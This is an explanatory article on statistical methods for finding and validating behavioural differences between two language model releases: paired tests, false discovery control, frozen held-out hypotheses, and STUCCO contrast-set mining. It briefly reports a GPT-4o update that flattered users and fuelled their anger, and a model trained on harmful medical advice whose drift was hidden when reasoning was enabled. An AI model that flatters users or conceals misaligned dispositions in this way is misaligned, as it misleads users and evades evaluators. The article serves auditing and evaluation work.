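# Interpretable two-sample tests and difference mining for comparing the behaviour of two language models

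## What does it mean to test where two language models behave differently?

An interpretable two-sample test is a statistical procedure for finding how two language models differ and checking whether the difference is real. A language model writes text by drawing one token (a word or word fragment) after another from a probability distribution. Given responses from two models, the procedure searches a set of candidate differences that a person can read, such as "model A uses tables more often", selects the best candidate, and tests it on responses not used in the search. It is based on the two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. The search is a form of data mining, and researchers who apply it to language models often call it model diffing.

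### An old release and a new one

In 2025 Google offered its model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite both as a stable release and as a newer preview. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave both versions the same 1,000 prompts, taken from real conversations between users and chatbots, and searched the responses for systematic differences. The stable version tended towards conversational narrative, while the preview used more headings, tables and mathematical notation, a change that nobody had documented. Direct counts confirmed the increase in tables, from 0.7% to 13.9% of responses, and in typeset equations, from 5.2% to 11.1%.

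A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, would probably have missed this, because a correct answer earns the same mark in a table as in a paragraph. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports a similar case in programming. Three successive releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus dropped every test function from the Rust code they were handling, and the next release, Opus 4.6, kept all 28. All four releases could write correct Rust, so scoring them on that would not have revealed the change.

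Sometimes the unmeasured difference matters much more than formatting. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The offline evaluations generally looked good and a small trial with users went well. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

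OpenAI promised to add the missing evaluation, but this closes only one gap after the fact, and the next may be hard to guess. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, measured how ending a question with "right?" changes how often a model agrees with the user. It raised the rate of agreement by 4 percentage points in early GPT models but lowered it by 28 in recent ones. Parikh had to think of testing "right?" before measuring its effect, whereas searching the models' responses for differences requires no such guess, provided that the prompts bring the difference out.

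### The object of the comparison

One response from each model is not enough to show that the models behave differently, because the same model will usually write two different texts when given the same prompt twice. A difference between two single responses may therefore be due to chance, as Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. A test should instead compare all the responses each model could give, along with their probabilities.

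Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, state the comparison formally. Let π be a probability distribution over prompts. In practice π is a prompt bank, the collection of prompts that both models receive. For a prompt x, the old model produces the response y with probability P(y | x) and the new model with probability Q(y | x). The null hypothesis, the claim that the test tries to reject, is that for every x and y

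H₀: π(x) P(y | x) = π(x) Q(y | x).

The alternative hypothesis is that the equality fails somewhere. The factor π(x), which appears on both sides, restricts the test to differences on prompts in the bank. For any other prompt, π(x) is zero, so both sides are zero and the equality holds however differently the models would have answered.

P and Q also depend on the decoding setting, which includes the temperature (how freely the model departs from its most probable token), the length limit, and the other rules that turn probabilities into text. Both models must run under the same setting, and changing that setting can change the result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows a similar effect with the option to reason before answering. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, a known share of which was subtly harmful. With reasoning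 on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same trained model's answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew.

A readable test usually tackles a narrower null hypothesis. Let f(x, y) equal 1 if the response contains a table and 0 if it does not. Each model then has a rate, the probability of a table when the prompt comes from π and the response from that model:

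r_P = Σ π(x) P(y | x) f(x, y), and likewise r_Q with Q in place of P, summing over all x and y.

The null hypothesis for this one feature is r_P = r_Q. If the two response distributions are identical, every feature has the same rate in both, so evidence that the table rates differ is also evidence against H₀. Equal table rates, however, do not imply identical distributions. Two models can use tables equally often and differ in everything else. They can even differ in when they use tables, if one prefers them for recipes and the other for code, and these differences cancel in the overall rate.

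### The statistics in one table

Suppose an old and a new release each answer the same 200 prompts once, and someone counts the responses that contain a table.

| | New release: table | New release: no table | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old release: table | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Old release: no table | 17 | 163 | 180 |
| Total | 32 | 168 | 200 |

The old release used tables on 10% of the prompts and the new one on 16%. The effect size measures how large this difference is, and here it is 6 percentage points.

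The difference between the two releases could be due to chance. They did the same thing on 178 prompts, which therefore favour neither release. On the other 22, exactly one release used a table, and the new release did so on 17 of them. If the releases were equally likely to use tables, each of the 22 would be like a fair coin toss, and the probability of a split at least as lopsided as 17 to 5, in either direction, would be about 0.017. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The calculation is called McNemar's exact test, and *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses it to compare a Yiddish model with a Llama model. For statistics without such a simple formula, researchers can use a permutation test, which shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times and recomputes the statistic after each shuffle. The p-value is then the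 share of shuffles that give a result at least as extreme as the real one.

A small p-value is evidence that two models differ, but it doesn't measure how much they differ or give the probability that they are the same. With 20,000 prompts instead of 200, a gap of one percentage point would typically give a p-value below 0.001. Whether one point matters is a separate judgement. *Position* (Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues, 2026) counts a change as a behavioural shift only if it exceeds a threshold suited to the application. In the paper's example, three successive versions of a model correctly urge users to call for medical help 80%, 90% and 20% of the time. With a threshold of 50 percentage points, only the drop from 90% to 20% counts as a shift.

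The calculation above paired the responses by prompt, since both releases answered the same prompts. If we knew only that tables appeared in 20 of one release's 200 responses and 32 of the other's, the p-value would rise to about 0.07. Some prompts are much more likely than others to produce a table, and pairing removes that variation from the comparison. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, likens the unpaired case to comparing two students who sat different years' exams, since the higher mark may only reflect easier questions.

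Wang also distinguishes between noise from the choice of prompts and noise from random sampling on each prompt. Averaging several responses per prompt reduces only the sampling noise, but that is often the larger part. On a coding benchmark of 164 questions, he estimates that the smallest difference that would typically reach a p-value of 0.05 is 11 points for unpaired single responses, 8 for paired ones, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging. Treating ten responses to one prompt as ten independent observations makes the result look more precise than it is. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives corrected standard errors for such clusters.

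Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. In practice, it is used to choose the number of prompts. Suppose we want an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 16%, with 0.05 as the cut-off for the p-value. By the standard formulas, an unpaired test needs about 490 responses from each model. A paired test needs about 240 shared prompts if the models disagree as often as they do in the table. This reduction is typical. Across 40 pairs of real models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired test.

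Changes in rare behaviours take many more responses to detect. Kaplan asks how to interpret a rise in the rate of misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9%. On 200 prompts, that is roughly one response against two, and an unpaired test would need about 4,000 responses from each model for the same 80% chance of detecting the difference. He therefore asks for a null test, which compares two samples from one unchanged model and should find no difference. He also wants studies that report no change to state how large a change they could have missed.

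Testing many candidates also makes it more likely that some will pass by chance. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau et al., 2026) tests one candidate in each of 135 groups of prompts. If the models were identical and each candidate only had to reach a p-value of 0.05, about seven would pass by chance. The usual remedy is to control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false findings among those reported. The Benjamini–Hochberg method ranks the p-values of the m candidates from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts every candidate up to that rank. Under standard assumptions, this keeps the FDR at or below 5%.

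In the table example, the p-value of 0.017 would be significant in a single planned test. If it came from one of 40 candidates and the other 39 showed nothing, it would not be significant after correction, because the smallest p-value would have to be 0.00125 or less. The correction must count every comparison made. The software library *evalci* (2026) enforces this by correcting across all comparisons, not just those a user wants to report.

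### Whether, how and where

Whether two models differ is a narrower question than how they differ. Gao and colleagues tested whether 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models differed from Meta's own release, and found that 11 gave responses with a different distribution. Their test is opaque, meaning that its statistic detects a difference without identifying what differs.

Describing how the models differ requires a readable hypothesis, which is a candidate difference that a person can understand and check on a single response or pair of responses, such as "the new release uses more tables". A readable hypothesis also gives a developer something to act on, which a bare rejection of H₀ does not.

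Two models may differ mainly on certain prompts, and an average over all prompts can hide this. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why its models began to fill their metaphors with goblins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and no evaluation failed. Users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality received only 2.5% of all responses, but those responses contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", which implies that the word was nearly 80 times as frequent there as elsewhere. A prompt bank without the Nerdy setting would have shown a much smaller effect. Similarly, the drift in Kaplan's models was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour, so a single overall score would have missed it.

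### What makes a set of candidates readable

Every method can express only certain differences, and these make up its hypothesis space. The space is readable if a person can understand each member and decide whether a given response fits it. Readable does not yet mean useful. Kempf and colleagues give "Model A uses '|' more often" as an example of a hypothesis that is too narrow, and "Model A produces better responses" as one too broad to act on. The methods in use draw on four kinds of candidate:

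- conjunctions of attributes, such as "contains a table and runs to more than 300 words";
- sparse directions, which are weighted sums of many numerical measurements with nearly all the weights at zero, so that a person can read off the few that count;
- sentences in plain language, usually written by another language model;
- labelled features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a few active features out of many, which can often be given a name.

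In data mining, a contrast set is a conjunction of attributes whose frequency differs meaningfully between groups. Kralj Novak, Lavrač and Webb (2009) class the search for contrast sets as a method for finding interpretable differences between groups.

The term "contrast set" has an unrelated meaning in natural-language processing. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), it is a group of test examples that experts make by editing an input slightly so that the correct answer changes, as when "a delightful film" becomes "a dreadful film" in a test of sentiment. These sets test whether a single model's answers change when they should. Only the data miners' meaning is relevant to comparing two models.

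### The procedure in four steps

1. Search. The analyst divides the prompts into an exploration set, used to find candidates, and a held-out set. All responses to a prompt stay on the same side of the division. Pope and colleagues typically show 20 pairs of responses from the exploration set to a language model, the proposer, which writes one sentence on how the two sides differ.
2. Freeze. The analyst fixes the wording of the candidate, its direction (which model does more of it) and the scoring rule before examining the held-out set. This keeps the error rates of the test valid, because chance patterns that shaped the search cannot also count as its confirmation.
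3. Test. A judge, which may be a person or a language model, scores held-out responses against the frozen hypothesis without knowing which model wrote them. In the design of Pope and colleagues the score runs from 0 to 100. A rank test then checks whether the scores separate the two models in the predicted direction, and the Benjamini–Hochberg method holds the FDR at 5%.
4. Report the size. This may be a difference in rates with its margin of error, which for the 200 prompts above is 6 points, give or take about 4.5. Pope and colleagues report the AUC, the probability that a score ranks a random response from one model above a random response from the other, with 0.5 as chance. They also compute it on other groups of prompts, to see how far the difference carries.

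The choice of measure affects how large a difference looks. If the score is whether a response contains a table, and ties count as half, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference in rates. For the two Gemini versions, that is about 0.57, close to chance, although the newer one used tables roughly twenty times as often. Most responses from either version contain no table, so a single response seldom shows which version wrote it.

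## Why must a difference be frozen before it is tested?

A search that tries enough candidates will find a "difference" between two identical models. Suppose an analyst counts 200 features in the responses of two models that behave alike, and accepts any feature with a p-value of 0.05 or less. If the tests are independent, about ten features pass, and the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, recalls a cartoon about the same error, in which enough colours of jelly bean are tested for a link with acne that one eventually passes.

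The best of the 200 features will look convincing, with a p-value that is typically about 0.0035. If each feature varied as much as tables did in the earlier example with 200 prompts, the best one would show a gap of about 7 percentage points, even though its true gap is zero. That is larger than the 6-point gap in the earlier example. On fresh responses, the same feature has no advantage over the other 199, so it passes the test about 5% of the time and its gap averages zero.

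### Why the size of the search drops out

The search is a procedure that turns the exploration set E into a hypothesis h. It can involve counting, a language model, a person's hunch, or all three. Once E is given, h is a constant, just as if the analyst had thought of it before collecting any data. If h is false, an ordinary test on the held-out set T accepts it with a probability of at most 5%:

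P(p-value of h on T ≤ 0.05 | E) ≤ 0.05.

Because T is independent of E, this bound holds for every exploration set the search could have received, and therefore on average over all of them. The argument does not depend on the number of candidates. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018), which deals with experiments whose outcomes are written answers, also concludes that once the analyst has locked the coding rule, it no longer matters how many other rules she tried.

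Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025), in *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, prove a version for searches that use language models. They use a permutation test on the held-out texts. If b of B shuffles give a result at least as good as the real labels do, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + B).

Adding one to the numerator and denominator of the p-value counts the real labelling as one of the possible shuffles, so with 999 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. The test keeps its error rate at any sample size and for any algorithm that proposes the difference, as long as the algorithm had no access to the held-out labels. It can read the held-out texts if it does not know which group each came from. A language model used as the proposer would violate this condition if it had memorised the held-out responses and their labels during training.

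Freezing the difference also fixes what the test measures. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* describes a hypothetical experiment with four people. Two would write about a candidate's morals if treated and about taxes if not. The other two would write about polarization if treated and about immigration if not. If the first two are treated, the analyst sees only morals and immigration, and builds her categories from those. If one person from each pair is treated, she sees all four topics. If she uses the same data to build the categories and estimate the effect, the quantity she estimates depends on the random assignment.

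### What to fix, and how each part leaks

The first thing to freeze is the wording of the difference. In one experiment in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, 1,000 people explained how the government should treat a man who had entered the country illegally. The researchers labelled the topics of the answers using three categories chosen in advance (prison, deport, allow to stay), then opened the test set and realised that some labels were wrong. Correcting the labels after seeing the test set would have defeated the purpose of holding it out. They ran the experiment again with another 1,000 people, and this time two team members labelled the topics independently and agreed on the labels before opening the test set.

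The direction of the difference must be fixed in advance because a one-sided test, such as the one Pope and colleagues use, puts the whole 5% false-positive allowance on the predicted side. An analyst who looks at the held-out data first and then predicts whichever side is ahead has a false-positive rate of 10%.

If the analyst can choose among several judges after seeing their results, the choice of judge becomes another search. The judge's version must also stay the same. If the provider updates it between scoring the old model's responses and the new model's, a change in the judge can look like a difference between the models. But freezing the judge does not make it accurate. Modarressi and colleagues describe a judge that counts any text about a vehicle, even a boat, as one that "talks about cars". The held-out test could then correctly find that two groups of texts differ even though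 the sentence describing the difference is wrong. They therefore have a person score the held-out texts before the group labels become available.

The scoring rule includes every step between a response and the number that enters the test. Suppose a judge gives scores from 0 to 100 and the analyst counts a response as a match above some cut-off. Trying cut-offs of 50, 60 and 70 on the held-out set gives a spurious difference three chances to pass the test. Deciding afterwards whether to exclude refusals or truncated responses has the same effect.

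Finally, if the analyst uses an ordinary p-value, she must decide in advance how many held-out prompts to use. If she tests after every 100 prompts, up to five times, and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 14%. Some tests allow repeated looks, including those based on e-values, a measure of evidence designed for that purpose.

Revising a failed hypothesis and testing it again on the same held-out responses turns those responses into exploration data. Penn Today reports a demonstration on pure noise, comparable to a study of 20,000 patients and 10,000 possible predictors of lung cancer. Ordinary reuse of a held-out set made 500 of the predictors look significant. The researchers' tool, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the results, correctly identified no significant predictors. A simpler remedy is to collect new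 held-out data for the revised hypothesis.

Other people also need to be able to check that the hypotheses were frozen before they were tested. A language model may not write the same hypotheses twice, so publishing the code is not enough. Modarressi and colleagues recommend publicly archiving the hypotheses themselves before opening the remaining data. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* suggests that a third party, such as a survey firm, could hold the test set until then.

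### The prompt is the unit

Suppose one prompt asks about life on a farm, and the new model mentions goats in most of its answers. If some of these answers are in the exploration set and others are in the held-out set, the proposer may write "the new model mentions goats more often", and the held-out answers will support it. The difference is real for that prompt but may not appear on any other. Pope and colleagues prevent this leak by putting all the responses to a prompt on the same side of the split. Paraphrases of a prompt should stay together for the same reason.

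The test must also account for which responses share a prompt, because responses to the same prompt are not independent observations. If 20 prompts each have ten pairs of responses, there are 200 differences to average. When any two differences from the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, the variance of that average is 1 + 9ρ times what it would be for 200 independent differences. With ρ = 0.3 the factor is 3.7, so the 200 differences carry about as much information as 54 independent ones. A test that ignored this correlation would find a difference about 31% of the time when none exists, instead of 5%.

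One solution is to compare the models within each prompt and treat each prompt's result as a single observation. Suppose the frozen hypothesis is that the new release uses more tables. Each release answers each of eight held-out prompts five times, and the analyst counts the answers that contain a table.

| Prompt | Old release | New release | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | +3 |
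| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 7 | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 17 | +10 |

If the releases behave alike, swapping the labels "old" and "new" on any prompt gives an equally likely result. The six non-zero differences therefore have 2⁶ = 64 equally likely patterns of signs. The total is 10 or more in three of them: the observed pattern, the one with all six positive, and the one with only prompt 6 negative. The one-sided p-value is 3/64, or about 0.047. Applying Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two rates, as if the 80 responses were independent would give about 0.013. With hundreds of prompts there are too many patterns to list, so a computer draws swaps at random and applies the formula given by Modarressi and colleagues.

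### What the split costs

Data used in the search cannot be reused in the test. In the earlier example, a paired test needed about 240 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in table use from 10% to 16%. If the analyst has only those 240 prompts and uses half of them for the search, that chance falls to about 50%.

An even split between discovery and testing is only a default. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* used 10% of its 113,424 complaints to a US consumer-finance regulator for discovery and kept 90% for the test. Splitting the data is also less of a problem with language models than in most experiments, because an analyst who can find more suitable prompts can generate more responses.

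The result also depends on which prompts fall on each side of the split. Pope and colleagues ran their whole procedure three times on a model after editing a few of its stored facts. On one prompt bank, an average of 41 of the 135 hypotheses passed, with a standard deviation of 12 between runs. The models and the proposer are also random, so the split may not account for all of this variation. An analyst can repeat the split to see how stable a finding is, but reporting only the most favourable split is another form of searching.

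One alternative is to use all the data for both purposes and correct for the entire search. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 200 features would need a p-value of 0.00025 or less. The divisor must include every candidate the search could have selected, even those it never formally tested. Webb (2007), in *Discovering Significant Patterns*, criticises an early contrast-set program, STUCCO, for counting only the candidates it tested. For a supermarket dataset with 16,470 products, Webb counts 1.66 × 10²³ possible rules with up to five conditions. Nobody can count the sentences a language model might have written, so this correction is of little use with a proposer.

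A second alternative is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole search. If the two models answered the same prompts, the analyst swaps "old" and "new" at random within each prompt, reruns the search from the beginning, and records the best p-value it finds. After many repetitions, the analyst accepts a finding from the real labels only if its p-value is lower than the best p-values from at least 95% of the shuffled searches. This method uses all the data and accounts for overlap between candidates. For example, "uses tables" and "uses the '|' character" are nearly the same feature, so testing both creates less risk of a false positive than testing two unrelated features, but the Bonferroni correction is equally strict in both cases.

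Liu, Zhang and Wong compared all three approaches in *Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining* and found that shuffling had the most power but took a great deal of computation. They reduced the computation by listing the patterns once, since shuffling the labels does not change which records contain a pattern. This shortcut does not work with a proposer, which reads the labels and would write new hypotheses after each shuffle. Pope and colleagues put the cost of generating and validating a hypothesis at about $0.09, or $12 for 135 hypotheses. Repeating that search 999 times would cost about $12,000.

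Shuffling also cannot show that both parts of a compound description matter. It simulates two models that do not differ at all, which is the right comparison for testing whether "the new release uses more long tables". But the new release might use more tables of every length, in which case "long" is unnecessary. Webb points out that no single way of scrambling the data makes each part of a compound pattern irrelevant in turn.

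### Held-out testing against direct correction

Webb compared held-out testing with direct correction on rules of the form "records with these attributes tend to have that attribute". When comparing two models, the last attribute would be which model wrote the response.

He first generated 100 datasets of pure noise, each with 10,000 records and 100 yes-or-no variables. Three searches without a proper correction, one of which used a p-value cut-off of 0.05, each reported 1,000 rules on every dataset, the maximum allowed, and all of them were false. Direct correction, with a cut-off of about 4 × 10⁻¹², reported no rules, and neither did the three searches that ended with a held-out test.

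To compare power, Webb planted true rules in simulated data and varied the number of records, the number of conditions allowed in a rule, and the number of candidates passed to the held-out test. Held-out testing used half of the records for the search. In one simulation, all 40 true rules had a single condition, and direct correction and the best held-out variant always came within two rules of each other. The other simulation had 83 true rules, many with several conditions, and the size of the search affected which method found more. With 16,000 records and one condition allowed, direct correction found an average of 14.0 of the 16 true rules available, while held-out testing found 10.2. With four conditions allowed, direct correction found 32.3 of the 83. Held-out testing found 39.0 when the search could pass on up to 100 candidates that had already reached a p-value of 0.05, but only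 25.1 when it could pass on up to 10,000. Across both approaches, false findings occurred in only 0.5% of runs in the first simulation and 1.0% in the second, below the 5% limit.

Webb then used ten real datasets. Their true rules are unknown, so he could only count how many rules each approach accepted. Direct correction accepted the most on three datasets and held-out testing on seven. On a record of visits to an online shop, raising the limit from two conditions to five reduced the rules accepted by direct correction from 5,995 to 4,503, while those accepted by held-out testing fell only from 7,386 to 7,200. Webb notes that the overall result is partly due to the design. He had excluded rare patterns, and a lower threshold for rarity would have helped direct correction and might have hurt held-out testing. *Layered Critical Values* (Webb, 2008) later used different cut-offs for different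 parts of the search space and recovered some of the patterns that direct correction misses.

Direct correction is therefore a serious option for a short, fixed list of features, especially when data are scarce. Held-out testing works better for large searches, and an analyst can add it to any search without knowing how the search works. This makes it the natural choice when a language model writes the candidates.

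### Ten hypotheses, two corrections

A search often produces several frozen hypotheses. If ten are false and the analyst tests each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. She must still correct for these ten, though not for the thousands the search may have discarded. Suppose their held-out p-values, in order, are as follows.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Accept? | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off | Accept? |
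|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | yes | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.005 | no | 0.015 | yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | no | 0.020 | yes |
| 5 | 0.023 | 0.005 | no | 0.025 | yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | no | 0.030 | no |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.005 | no | 0.035 | no |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.005 | no | 0.040 | no |
| 9 | 0.48 | 0.005 | no | 0.045 | no |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.005 | no | 0.050 | no |

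Without a correction, six hypotheses would pass. Two pass under Bonferroni, which uses a cut-off of 0.05/10 = 0.005 for every hypothesis. Five pass under Benjamini–Hochberg, which here uses a cut-off of 0.005 times the hypothesis's rank. The third hypothesis has a p-value of 0.017, above its cut-off of 0.015, but it passes because the fourth and fifth meet theirs.

Bonferroni keeps the probability of even one false finding at or below 5%, while Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the FDR at or below that level. The FDR is an average over many uses of the method, so it does not imply that each of the five accepted hypotheses has a 95% chance of being true. Liu and colleagues recommend the stricter Bonferroni guarantee for definitive results and the FDR for exploratory work that a follow-up study will check. A developer who would delay a release over a single finding has reason to prefer Bonferroni, while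 one compiling a list of changes to investigate can use Benjamini–Hochberg.

Bonferroni's guarantee holds however the hypotheses are related. The standard guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a particular way, and tests run on the same responses may not meet either condition. Webb recommends a stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli that allows any form of dependence. For ten hypotheses, it divides each Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off by about 2.93, and only the first hypothesis in the table would pass.

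## How do contrast sets find differences?

Freezing and held-out testing work with any method of searching for candidates. One method that doesn't need a language model is to describe every record by a fixed list of attributes and search for contrast sets. According to Kralj Novak and colleagues, Stephen Bay and Michael Pazzani first defined this task, and STUCCO is their algorithm for it.

Their best-known example uses US census records to compare people with PhDs and people with bachelor's degrees. *Detecting Change in Categorical Data* (Dwyer, 2007), a set of slides on the algorithm, reports that 2.7% of the PhD holders worked in sales, against 15.8% of the bachelor's degree holders. "Occupation = sales" is an attribute-value pair, and a contrast set is a conjunction of one or more such pairs, with each attribute appearing at most once. "Male and earning over $50,000" is a contrast set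 with two pairs, true of 61.8% of the PhD holders and 34.8% of the bachelor's degree holders.

### The two conditions

The support of a conjunction c in a group G is the share of G's records for which c is true. STUCCO looks for conjunctions that meet two conditions. The first is that, for some pair of groups i and j,

P(c | Gᵢ) ≠ P(c | Gⱼ),

which requires a statistical test, since the data are only a sample. The second is that the gap is large enough to matter:

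maxᵢⱼ |support(c, Gᵢ) − support(c, Gⱼ)| ≥ δ.

The analyst chooses δ, which was 1 percentage point for the census data.

For the first condition STUCCO uses the chi-square test. It compares the observed count O in each cell of a table with the count E that would be expected if support were the same in every group. E is the row total times the column total, divided by the number of records, and the statistic is

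χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

In a hypothetical example from Satsangi's *Data Mining Using Contrast-sets* (2011), 194 of 554 people with an undergraduate degree have a high income, compared with 355 of 866 with a postgraduate degree. The gap is 6 percentage points, so it meets the second condition if δ is 5 points. The statistic is about 5.1, which gives a p-value of 0.024, low enough to be significant in a single test.

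### How STUCCO searches

STUCCO puts all the attribute-value pairs in a fixed order and arranges the conjunctions in a tree with the empty conjunction at the root. Each branch adds a pair that comes later in the order than those already present, so the tree includes "male and sales" without repeating it as "sales and male". The algorithm goes through the tree level by level, starting with single pairs, then conjunctions of two, then of three. At each level it scans the data, counts the records in each group that match each conjunction, and checks both conditions.

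It can skip much of the tree because an extra requirement never makes a conjunction true of more records. This gives three reasons to abandon a branch:

- **The support is too low.** If support is below δ in every group, it will be below δ for every longer version too. Two numbers between 0 and δ cannot be δ apart.
- **The expected counts are too small.** The chi-square test is unreliable when an expected count is below about 5. The expected number of matches can only fall as the conjunction grows, so no valid test is possible further down.
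- **The best possible χ² is too low.** Suppose a conjunction matches 20 of 1,000 records in one group and 15 of 1,000 in the other. The largest χ² that a longer version could reach is about 20, if it kept all 20 matches in the first group and none in the second. If even that would miss the cut-off, the branch is hopeless, because the cut-off never becomes more lenient with depth.

Satsangi instead describes the first rule as abandoning a branch when the gap between the groups is below δ. That version would be unsafe, because two groups can be equally likely to match each part of a conjunction and still differ on the whole conjunction. Such differences are often the most interesting.

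STUCCO also drops a conjunction that has the same support as a shorter version of itself. If every husband in the data is male, adding "male" to "husband", or to any longer conjunction that contains "husband", doesn't change which records match.

The cut-off for the p-value depends on the level l and on |C_l|, the number of candidates there:

α_l = min( α / (2ˡ × |C_l|), α_(l−1) ).

This Bonferroni correction gives half of the total allowance α to single pairs, a quarter to conjunctions of two, an eighth to conjunctions of three, and so on, so the shares never add up to more than α. However, Azevedo repeats Webb's objection in *Rules for Contrast Sets* that |C_l| counts only the candidates tested, so the true error rate can exceed α.

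The last step removes results that a reader could have predicted. STUCCO reports single attribute-value pairs first, and a longer conjunction only if its frequency differs from the frequency predicted from its parts. In the census data, 81% of the PhD holders were men and 14% were managers. If the two were independent, 11.3% would be male managers. The actual figure was 10.9%, close enough that STUCCO leaves the conjunction out. It keeps "male and earning over $50,000" because the predicted figure for bachelor's degree holders was 28.5% and the actual figure was 34.8%. For longer conjunctions, a log-linear model estimates how often all the parts occur together from how often smaller combinations do. Bay and Pazzani (2000), in *Discovering and Describing Category Differences*, report that this filter can shrink the output by more than a factor of ten.

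### Comparing two classifiers

Bay and Pazzani also used STUCCO to compare predictive models. In *Characterizing Model Errors and Differences*, they had pairs of classifiers predict whether each person in a set of 16,281 census records earned more than $50,000. They marked each record by whether the two predictions agreed, and STUCCO searched for conjunctions on which agreement was unusually high or low. One pair was naive Bayes, which treats the attributes as independent, and SuperParent, which allows some dependence between them. The two agreed on 86% of records overall, but agreement was 18 percentage points lower for people in transport jobs and 12 points higher for those in miscellaneous services.

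A decision tree can also produce readable rules for telling two groups apart, and the same work tried one called C5. On two very similar classifiers, C5 produced 685 rules, with a median effect of only two records beyond what average agreement would predict. STUCCO produced 123 rules, with a median effect of 64 records. The results differ because C5 keeps dividing the data into small, pure subsets, and once a rule covers some records, C5 does not look for other descriptions of them.

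The two programs also have different goals. A decision tree looks for conjunctions that predict which group a record belongs to, so it seeks a large |P(G₁ | c) − P(G₂ | c)|, while STUCCO seeks a large |P(c | G₁) − P(c | G₂)|. In data on students admitted to the University of California, Irvine, 39.8% of those who enrolled were native English speakers, compared with 47.9% of those who did not. This difference is nearly useless for predicting what one student will do, but it affects many students. Bay and Pazzani showed four faculty and staff involved in admissions the 30 rules with the largest effects from each program. Three preferred STUCCO's set and the fourth had no preference, and two rated STUCCO's rules as significantly more insightful. Four people are too few to settle the matter, but developers comparing two releases are in a similar position to the admissions staff, because they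 want a description of what changed and already know which release produced each response.

We know of no published study that applies STUCCO to language model responses, though one may exist. The method is simple to adapt, because the responses from each release form one group.

### An invented example with two language models

The models and numbers in this example are invented. An old and a new release each answer the same 4,000 prompts once, and the analyst splits the prompts evenly between the exploration set and the held-out set. Three attributes describe the prompt: its topic (medical, legal, coding, cooking or travel), its length (short or long) and its language (English, Spanish or German). Three more describe the response: whether it is a refusal, whether it contains a table, and whether it hedges (qualifies its claims).

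On the 2,000 exploration prompts, the old release refuses 6.0% of the time and the new one 6.1%. These overall rates are too similar to show a change in behaviour. The breakdown by topic and language follows.

| Exploration prompts | Number | Refusals, old | Refusals, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Spanish | 100 | 8 | 40 |
| Medical, other languages | 300 | 27 | 20 |
| Other topics, Spanish | 300 | 20 | 14 |
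| Other topics, other languages | 1,300 | 65 | 48 |
| Total | 2,000 | 120 | 122 |

The new release refuses five times as many medical questions in Spanish and slightly fewer questions of every other kind, so the overall refusal rate stays the same.

The six attributes have 16 values in total, which can form 1,943 conjunctions. Both releases received the same prompts, so "medical and Spanish" can show a difference only when combined with an attribute of the response. With δ at 1 point and α at 0.05, the search finds the change in three steps. The cut-offs below account for every possible conjunction of the same length, which also addresses Azevedo's objection.

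| Conjunction | Support, old | Support, new | p-value | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 6.0% | 6.1% | 0.89 | 0.0016 |
| Refusal, medical | 1.75% | 3.0% | 0.009 | 0.00012 |
| Refusal, Spanish | 1.4% | 2.7% | 0.004 | 0.00012 |
| Refusal, medical, Spanish | 0.4% | 2.0% | 0.000003 | 0.000018 |

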